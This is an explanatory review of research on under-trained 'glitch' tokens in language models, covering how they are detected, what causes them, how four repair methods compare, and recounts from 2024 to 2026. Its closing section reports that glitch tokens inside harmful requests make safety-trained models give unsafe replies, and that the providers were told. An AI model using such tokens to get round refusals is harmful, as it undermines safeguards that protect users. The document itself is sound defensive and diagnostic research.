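For most models, nobody outside the company can count how often a token occurred in training. OLMo is an exception, so Land and Bartolo compared their indicators with the token counts from the first pass through OLMo v1.7's training text. All the indicators correlated strongly with the counts, across ten orders of magnitude. The tokens with the lowest indicator scores also all failed the prompts.

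To find out what the 2% cut-off misses, they ran the prompts on all 49,575 testable tokens of the same model. This confirmed 191 tokens, against 175 when they tested only the top 993 candidates. The shortcut therefore finds 92% of the severe failures for a fiftieth of the work. Outside the candidates, only 16 of more than 48,000 tokens failed. (Other versions of the indicator confirm 177 to 179, so little depends on the choice.)

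The smooth relation between embedding norm and token frequency doesn't hold in every model. In *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) examined tokens for single bytes in four recent open models. Of the 128 byte values that UTF-8 sets aside for characters beyond basic English ones, 13 can't occur in valid text. In all four models, exactly these 13 had embeddings with far smaller norms than normal. But in Qwen3.5-9B, the norm rises with frequency only up to 0.96, for tokens that make up about one in 180,000, and then falls to 0.79 for the most common ones. Embedding rows that no text can select have a norm of 0.20, so never-trained tokens still stand out, but the norm is a poor guide to how often a well-trained token occurred.

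### Borrowed tokenizers

A correlation within one model could have other explanations, since rare tokens also tend to be long and odd. Comparing models that share a vocabulary but were trained on different text helps rule these out.

| Model | Tokenizer | Confirmed under-trained tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | built for GPT-2 | 67 of 999 tested |
| GPT-J 6B | borrowed from GPT-2 | 200 of 999 |
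| Phi-2 | borrowed from GPT-2 | 103 of 999 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | built on the model's own training text | 10 of 993 |
| Pythia 6.7B | same as GPT-NeoX | 14 of 993 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | borrowed from GPT-NeoX | 178 of 993 |

In both families, the models that borrowed a tokenizer do worse. " SolidGoldMagikarp" is a confirmed token in GPT-J and Phi-2 but not in GPT-2, where Land and Bartolo confirmed related strings such as " RandomRedditor". GPT-2 may never have seen the name in training either, since it appears zero times in OpenWebText, so a lack of training does not always produce a failure severe enough for this test.

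The most striking comparison seems to be between GPT-NeoX and OLMo, whose counts of confirmed tokens differ by more than a factor of ten even though their vocabularies are nearly the same. The comparison isn't controlled, however, because OLMo v1.7 shrinks its unread embeddings towards zero and GPT-NeoX doesn't. Land and Bartolo suspect that this difference affects how badly a model handles rare tokens.

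*MUTANT* (2025), a study of tokenizers for Indian languages, controlled more variables. The researchers trained two small models with the same design on the same text, using vocabularies of similar size that shared their first 90%. For the last 10%, one tokenizer went on merging parts of words in the usual way, while the other also merged whole words into phrases. The researchers planted dummy tokens that never occurred in the text and looked for real tokens with similar embeddings. The usual tokenizer had far more of them. The researchers did not test how the models responded to these tokens, but the comparison shows that the choice of vocabulary alone can create under-trained tokens.

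In the models Land and Bartolo examined, severely under-trained tokens typically make up 0.1–1% of the vocabulary, though some models fall outside this range. In Qwen1.5 32B, whose developers had extended OpenAI's GPT-4 tokenizer to over 150,000 entries, 2,450 of 2,966 candidates failed, or 1.6% of the vocabulary. Because 83% of the candidates failed, there are probably many more under-trained tokens below the cut-off.

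Missing text can't fully explain these counts. Gemma 2B has 3,161 confirmed tokens, while Gemma 7B, with the same vocabulary, has 800. Command R has 306, and the larger Command R+ has 75. Either the larger models were trained on more examples of the rare tokens, or they handle rarely trained tokens better, and the counts don't show which.

Because some models share tokenizers, Land and Bartolo could also test models whose weights are not public. They gave these models Python code containing a list of "passwords", which were really suspect tokens, and asked for the same list with one entry per line. OpenAI's models from before GPT-4o changed many of the tokens that had failed in open models with the same tokenizer. Some suspect tokens also caused errors in Anthropic's Claude 2.1, but none did in Claude 3, which apparently has a different tokenizer.

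### How the tokens get in

StarCoder2, a family of models for writing code, has a tokenizer whose training text is public, so Land and Bartolo could trace several of its long under-trained tokens to one document. That document showed how long a Java variable name can be by repeating a run-together piece of "Lorem ipsum" filler text. Another token, "Ostschwizertütsch", a name for eastern Swiss German, came from one file of solutions to a Wordle game. BPE counts how often a pair occurs but ignores how many documents it occurs in, so one repetitive file can permanently add a string to the vocabulary. Land and Bartolo suggest limiting how much a single document can add to a pair's count.

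Other cases look like processing errors. The Yi model has tokens such as "nConsequently" and "nInterestingly", where the "n" is probably left over from a line break code. In GPT-2, the tab and the carriage return appear untrained, although users can easily type or paste them. Something must have removed or replaced these characters before training.

Because of such cases, Land and Bartolo advise developers to process text the same way when building the tokenizer, training the model and using it, and to build the tokenizer on text that resembles the training text. Once the tokenizer is finished, developers should convert every token to text and back to find unreachable ones. They should also look for under-trained tokens after a small trial run, while the vocabulary is still easy to change. It is not clear that many developers do this. *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (2026) still describes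 under-trained tokens as seldom discovered.

### Twenty tokens or 2,298

The two 2024 studies have two models in common, but their counts differ widely. The totals for Li and colleagues are inferred from their GlitchHunter evaluation.

| Model | Li and colleagues | Land and Bartolo |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | about 2,298 (chat version) | 20 |
| GPT-2 XL | 349 | 67 |

Most of the gap probably comes from different definitions of failure. Suppose a model gives the right token a probability of 40% and a wrong one 45%. At temperature 0 it produces the wrong one, and a test that compares answers marks the token as a glitch token. The same token passes Land and Bartolo's test, because 40% is far above their 1% threshold. Their prompts also show the token many times, while the examples in Li's prompts show other strings. The evaluation behind these totals probably used only repetition, and the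 three-task test would widen the gap further.

Land and Bartolo also tested only the top candidates, 639 in Llama 2 7B. That limit doesn't explain their low count, because 619 of those candidates passed. Testing every token in OLMo added only 16 to the count. The model version may matter more. Li and colleagues used the chat version of Llama 2, whose extra training can change how it responds to a request, while Land and Bartolo list the model without the "chat" label.

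GPT-2 XL has no chat version, and its 349 tokens may be the list from Text-Davinci-003. Li and colleagues' percentages for the five token types in Text-Davinci-003 match 28, 91, 127, 59 and 44 tokens, which add up to 349.

Land and Bartolo acknowledge that their strict threshold clears some tokens that still cause wrong output in normal use, so the smaller counts are not necessarily more accurate. The threshold can also flag tokens wrongly, for instance when a model keeps translating a foreign word into English instead of repeating it. They describe the relation between indicators and behaviour as noisy, and say that the indicators for the prediction table are heuristics based on a working hypothesis about training. All their models use BPE, so the results may not carry over to Unigram, another way of building a vocabulary, which doesn't leave intermediate fragments behind.

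### Well-trained tokens that also fail

Jang, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers*, tested whether missing training was the only cause of the failures, in which case well-trained tokens would be safe. They used the partial characters that Land and Bartolo had left out.

In one example from Jang and colleagues, one token contains the first two bytes of the Hindi letter "ट", and another contains its last byte followed by the whole Chinese character "能". Together they form valid text, "ट能", which the tokenizer does split this way. But hardly anyone writes a Hindi letter directly before a Chinese one, so the two tokens have probably never appeared together in the model's training data. The researchers call such a pair an improbable bigram.

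They ranked each model's vocabulary by Land and Bartolo's indicators and discarded the less-trained half. They then formed up to 100 pairs per model from the incomplete tokens in the remaining half, always mixing scripts. For comparison, they replaced both tokens in each pair with complete tokens that ranked slightly lower. They counted a pair as a failure only if the model could not reproduce it under any of four prompts. They also repeated the test on the original pairs after splitting the text between characters, so that the model received "ट" and "能" separately.

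| Model | Incomplete tokens | Same text, cut between characters | Complete tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 5% | 0% |
| Exaone 3.0 7.8B | 77% | 50% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 33% | 12% | 0% |
| Mistral Nemo | 73% | 1% | 1% |
| Command R | 49% | 55% | 8% |

The complete tokens had slightly less training by the same measure but rarely failed, so a shortage of training for individual tokens can't explain the difference. The mixture of scripts could explain some of it, since the comparison pairs did not have to mix them. But most of the failures in Llama, Qwen and Mistral Nemo disappear in the middle column, where the same text is cut differently. Command R is the exception, and Jang and colleagues could not find out why. The tokenizer would never produce the middle column's cuts by itself, so the models were handling an unfamiliar sequence in that test too.

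They suggest that an incomplete token depends too much on its neighbours. It can only appear next to tokens that supply the missing bytes, and its stray byte could belong to many unrelated characters, so the model learns to interpret it from a small set of familiar neighbours. This is still a gap in training, because the model has not seen the token in other combinations, but no indicator that examines one token at a time can detect it. "Well-trained" here also only means that a token ranked in the better half.

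Land and Bartolo's evidence therefore supports missing training as a cause of the severe failures on single tokens, but not as the cause of every failure that starts in the tokenizer. Jang and colleagues propose removing incomplete tokens from the vocabulary, or preventing BPE from merging across the boundary between two characters. Developers have to make either change before they train the model, so neither helps models already in use.

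## Repairs and the effect on safety-trained models, 2024 to 2026

A repair for a model already in use has to work around the glitch tokens in the model's vocabulary. Zhang and colleagues, including Yuxi Li, published the first repair of this kind in August 2024. Their tool, GlitchProber, finds glitch tokens by their effect on a model's internal activity and then corrects that activity.

### GlitchProber

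A model passes its embeddings through a stack of layers (32 in Llama2-7b-chat). In each layer, an attention step determines how much the model draws on each earlier token, and a second step, the MLP, transforms each token's numbers separately. Zhang and colleagues recorded both steps while the model processed requests to repeat a token. They compared the glitch tokens they had found in Llama2-7b-chat with the same number of normal ones. The MLP values of normal tokens lay close together, while those of glitch tokens were widely scattered. The differences were largest in layers 19 to 31, near the output. Attention values also differed, and in Qwen-7B-Chat they mostly fell below 0.2 for normal tokens and above 0.8 for glitch tokens.

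GlitchProber searches a vocabulary by first prompting the model to repeat each token in a random 10% sample. It compresses the model's recorded activity to 75 numbers per token and trains a classifier to separate the tokens that failed from those that passed. It then runs the classifier on the rest of the vocabulary and repeats the test on every token the classifier flags.

Because of that last step, GlitchProber's reported precision of 100% is automatic. Its recall averaged 64% over five models, compared with 27% for GlitchHunter, although Li and colleagues had reported 63% for GlitchHunter on other models. The abstract reports an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.86, but the scores in the main results average 0.78.

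Enlarging the sample from 10% to 70% of the vocabulary raised recall in Llama 2 only from 69% to 78%, which is hard to explain. The larger sample should by itself contain about 70% of the glitch tokens, so the classifier apparently found only about a quarter of the rest, despite having seven times as many training examples.

GlitchProber's repair changes only the MLP step, because changes to attention could disrupt the relations between tokens. The tool uses a sample of normal tokens to find two groups of neurons (single values in the MLP): those that exceed 1 for more than 99% of the tokens, and those that never exceed 1. When the model processes a glitch token, the tool adds an amount β to each neuron in the first group and divides each neuron in the second by a factor α. It calculates β from how far the first group's values for glitch tokens fall below those for normal tokens, and α from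 the ratio between the two in the second group. In Llama 2 it does this in layers 19 to 28, since changes very close to the output made the repair less effective.

After this correction, the models could repeat 50.06% of their glitch tokens on average, ranging from 37.60% in Mistral-7B to 62.58% in Llama 2. Zhang and colleagues tested the repair only by asking the models to repeat tokens, so they did not show that the models could also use the repaired tokens in a sentence. The correction also lowered Llama 2's score on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, from 45.3% to 41.7%. Retraining the model on 3,000 examples of repetition lowered the score much further, to 22.9%, slightly below what guessing among four options would give.

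*GlitchMiner* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a later search method, needs no sample of known glitch tokens. It looks for tokens that leave the model most uncertain about what to write next when it has to repeat them. Starting from one token, it estimates this uncertainty for the 32 tokens with the nearest embeddings, tests the eight with the highest estimates, and continues from whichever of these leaves the model most uncertain. A token counts as a glitch token only if the model fails to repeat it under three different prompts. Across ten models, an average of 980 of the first 2,000 tokens tested were glitch tokens, compared with 886 for Land and Bartolo's embedding indicators.

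### Editing embeddings and adding an adapter

Tang, Qi and colleagues presented GlitchEdit in *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* at the USENIX Security conference in August 2026. The method mixes a glitch token's row in the embedding table with the rows of one to ten normal neighbours. It requires no retraining and doesn't slow the model down. But if the model uses tied embeddings, the edit can affect its output as well as its input. A badly placed row may also have neighbours that have little to do with the token's text.

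GlitchCleaner, from Fan and colleagues, leaves the original weights alone and adds an adapter, a small set of extra weights, to the MLP steps in the later layers. An affected weight table W becomes

W′ = W + λ (α/r) AB,

where A and B are two narrow tables that training fits to the glitch tokens, r is their width (4 here), and α is a scaling factor, also 4. The gate λ is 1 if the input contains a token from a list of known glitch tokens and 0 otherwise. With the gate closed, the model computes exactly what it did before. The adapter adds less than 0.1% to the number of weights.

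GlitchCleaner repaired an average of 86.88% of the glitch tokens in five models. Fan and colleagues trained the adapter with the same request wording that they used to find the tokens, so it may partly have learned to answer that one request. They compare their result with 50.08% for GlitchProber, which they calculated by applying its published repair rates to their own token counts, without rerunning it. In their speed tests, Llama 2 produced 66.3 tokens per second unmodified, 62.8 with GlitchCleaner and 11.8 with a simple version of GlitchProber.

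### GlitchPatch and the cutting of text

Both methods need access to the model's internals. GlitchPatch, which Tang and colleagues released in October 2026, changes only the sequence of tokens the model receives. Jang and colleagues had already found that several models could handle troublesome character pairs once the text was split into different tokens, and GlitchPatch applies a similar idea to single glitch tokens.

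The paper's example is "fortawesome". The tokenizer splits "fort awesome", with a space, into normal tokens, and the model correctly describes an icon library for web pages. Without the space, the text becomes a single glitch token, and the model describes a game about building forts. If the model received "fortawesome" as several familiar pieces, it might recognize the name without any change to the user's text.

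Tang and colleagues first tried to get such pieces by deleting the BPE merge rule that creates the glitch token, but this can break normal words. For example, "rastructure" is a glitch token in Qwen3.8-27B, and BPE also needs it as a step in building "Infrastructure", which is a normal token. Without the rule, the tokenizer splits "Infrastructure" into three tokens, and the model then fails the tests on a word that it handled before.

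Deleting the rules for all glitch tokens at once therefore increased failures overall. In Llama-3.1-8B, it repaired about 8,100 glitch tokens but broke about 10,300 normal ones. In Qwen3.8-27B, the share of failing tokens rose from 11.86% to 12.74%.

GlitchPatch keeps every merge rule and edits the tokenizer's output. By then, "Infrastructure" is already a single token whose number is not in GlitchPatch's table, so GlitchPatch leaves it unchanged. If "rastructure" remains as a separate token, the program replaces its number with the numbers of several normal tokens that spell the same text.

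The choice of pieces matters a great deal. Simply undoing the last merge for each glitch token, without touching other words, repaired only 38–44% of them in three models. GlitchPatch considers every way of building the text from normal tokens in the vocabulary, including combinations that BPE would never produce. It ranks them by how often the pieces and neighbouring pairs fail in a few quick tests, and then tries the best eight on twelve prompts about repetition, spelling and length. With the default settings, the score of a replacement is

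U = F/12 − 2B/P − 0.02 D/8,

where F is the number of prompts it fixes, B the number it breaks, P the number that the original token passed, and D the number of tokens it adds. Suppose the original passes six prompts, and a replacement fixes five of the others, breaks one and adds two tokens. Its score is 0.417 − 0.333 − 0.005, or about 0.08, which is just above the required 0.05. With a second broken prompt the score would be negative. The replacement must also pass seven further prompts before it enters the table.

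In Qwen3.8-27B, 5% of the glitch tokens have no usable replacement, because they are single bytes or other short units. The table also works for only one version of a model, so a developer has to rebuild it after any further training. Rebuilding it takes from 22 minutes to about two hours on eight A100 processors.

### How the repairs compare

Tang and colleagues tested all four repairs on ten models, counting a token as repaired only if it passed the three-task test afterwards.

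| Repair | What it changes | Glitch tokens repaired | Normal tokens broken, out of 1.58 million | Added response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlitchProber | internal activity | 24.63% | 382 | about 9.2% |
| GlitchEdit | embeddings | 58.39% | 182 | none |
| GlitchCleaner | an added adapter | 70.73% | 713 | about 1% |
| GlitchPatch | the way the text is cut | 85.10% | 0 | under 0.1% |

GlitchPatch's result of zero follows from its design, since normal tokens never enter the table. Its lead over the other methods warrants more caution because its own developers ran the comparison. The two lead authors, Kunsheng Tang and Peigui Qi, also wrote GlitchEdit, so two of the four methods are their own.

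GlitchProber does only half as well here as in its original evaluation. Its rate is only 22.9% even when repetition is the sole criterion, so the harder test doesn't explain the difference. Most of the models are newer, and Tang and colleagues had to choose the settings for each one, so either could be the reason.

Shorter pieces could also make a token easier to spell and count even if its embedding was fine. That can't fully explain GlitchPatch's success, since it repairs 82% of the tokens that fail at repetition.

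### The 2026 recount

Before the comparison, Tang and colleagues had to test every vocabulary entry in the ten models. Between 11.86% (Qwen3.8-27B) and 19.50% (Mistral-7B) of the entries failed at least one of the three tasks. Li and colleagues had put the share at about 4.3% in 2024, and Land and Bartolo, using a stricter test, typically confirmed 0.1–1%.

Between 15% and 29% of the failing tokens in each model failed only the length task. Tang and colleagues argue that these failures are specific to particular tokens, because at least 80% of each vocabulary passes that task. But the length of a long token is harder to count than that of a short one, however well the model has learned the token. Only 55% of all failing tokens failed the repetition task.

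As with Llama 2, the count for Mistral-7B depends on the prompt, and it also changes with the version of the model:

| Count by | Version | Test | Glitch tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | not specified | probably repetition | about 1,016, inferred from their tables |
| Zhang and colleagues | v0.1 | repetition | about 2,780 |
| Fan and colleagues | v0.1 | repetition | 2,539 |
| Fan and colleagues | v0.3 | repetition | 1,020 |
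| Tang and colleagues | v0.2 | repetition | 3,058 |
| Tang and colleagues | v0.2 | any of three tasks | 6,240 |

Fan and colleagues used the same request for both counts, so the drop from 2,539 to 1,020 must come from the model. They attribute the drop to more training data, though a change in how Mistral trained the model to follow instructions could have the same effect. Size also matters, as Llama-3.1-70B has 15,878 failing tokens, while the 8B model with the same vocabulary has 22,026.

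### Are current models affected?

The recount includes open models from 2026, such as Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4, so the problem has not disappeared. Very large models have it too. DeepSeek-V3-0324, with 685 billion parameters, answered "abcabcabcabc" when Fan and colleagues asked it to repeat "ennettuna".

The evidence is weaker for closed models. Tang and colleagues write that the problem persists in GPT-5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6, citing an online report for each, but only the GPT-5 report clearly shows a glitch token.

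In *What GPT-oss Leaks about OpenAI's Training Data*, Finke (2025) used the embeddings of gpt-oss to look for suspicious tokens. OpenAI had released the weights of this model, which shares its tokenizer with GPT-5. Finke asked the August 2025 version of GPT-5 to repeat "ауааԥсыра", the Abkhaz word for "population". It answered with a word in Malayalam, a language of southern India, that apparently means "people".

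The answer is wrong but close in meaning, which is odd for a token that was supposedly absent from the model's training data. One of DeepSeek's errors looks similar. When asked to spell "ispiele", from the German word "Beispiele" ("examples"), the model wrote "e-x-i-m-p-l-e". These models may have learned roughly what the tokens mean without learning how they are spelled.

The embeddings in gpt-oss also suggest that "untrained" is too simple a description. Finke found about 936 tokens with very small norms, but almost all were reserved entries or bytes that can't occur in valid text. Many of the strange strings, including Chinese phrases from gambling and adult websites, had unusually large norms. He asked OpenAI's models to translate 50 such Chinese tokens, four times each. The models recognized some tokens and consistently failed on others, whereas Claude 4 always answered correctly. A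 commenter cautioned that many factors can affect an embedding's norm.

The problem reported in Claude Opus 5 is different because it does not require a damaged vocabulary entry. Hruss (2026) described in *Opus 5 Glitch Text* how Anthropic's model sometimes responded to a short, unfinished message by continuing it, often with invented user requests. The message contained only common words and punctuation, and other wordings had the same effect. Nicholls (2026) collected several hundred of these replies in *What Claude Saw Below* and also thought the model was treating the message as text to complete. He has been unable to trigger the behaviour reliably in Opus 5 since 2 August 2026.

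For GPT-6, Tang and colleagues cite an OpenAI developer forum bug report whose title describes an endless loop of repeated tokens. Models can also fall into such loops on ordinary text, so a loop alone doesn't indicate a glitch token.

### Consequences for safety-trained models

After a model has learned to process text, developers train it to follow instructions and decline harmful requests, using examples of requests and suitable replies. These examples are mostly ordinary text, so a token that was rare in the earlier training will probably be rare in them too, and the later training is unlikely to correct its embedding. Safety training also relies on the model understanding the request. If a glitch token distorts the request, the model responds to something other than what the user wrote, and what it has learned about good replies may not apply.

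Tang and colleagues tested five models on more realistic tasks, using 2,000 randomly chosen glitch tokens per model. The models had to answer a question about something whose name contained the token, copy a sentence exactly, or complete a piece of code that used the token as a name. They got 45.2% right on average, and 67.8% after repair with GlitchPatch. Exact copying was the weakest task, and repair raised its accuracy from 39.5% to 65.7%. Tang and colleagues gave no score for similar inputs with normal tokens, so some of the remaining errors may reflect obscure names.

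These inputs were built to depend on the glitch token, which inputs rarely do in practice. Only 1.9% of the questions in four standard benchmarks contained a glitch token. GlitchPatch changed the input in 489 cases but the result in only seven, improving five and worsening two. Even without repair, models correctly answered 89% of questions about the normal text next to a glitch token. So most users will rarely notice the problem, even in a model where more than a tenth of the vocabulary fails the three-task test.

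Programming is more exposed to glitch tokens. In HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems, 7.6% of the cases contained one. Code also depends on exact names. An AI agent might read "fortawesome" in one file, write the name into another and pass it to a tool that installs software. If the agent garbles the name when first copying it, the later steps will use the wrong name even if they make no further errors. Product names and database fields carry the same risk. A person might spot the misspelling, but an automated chain of tools may have no step that compares the name with the original.

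There is also evidence that glitch tokens directly affect safety. The GlitchEdit paper reports unsafe replies across several model families and in commercial systems, and the researchers informed nine providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. In the later GlitchPatch tests, three models received harmful requests containing glitch tokens, and the share of harmful replies fell from 23.4% to 6.1% after repair. A language model judged the replies and agreed with two human judges on 93% of a sample of 100.

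The wording of the requests stayed the same, so the fall must come from the change in tokens. But Tang and colleagues give no rate for the same requests without glitch tokens. The models might have answered some of these requests anyway, and splitting text in an unusual way could itself make a refusal more or less likely. So it is unknown how much of the original 23.4% the glitch tokens caused.
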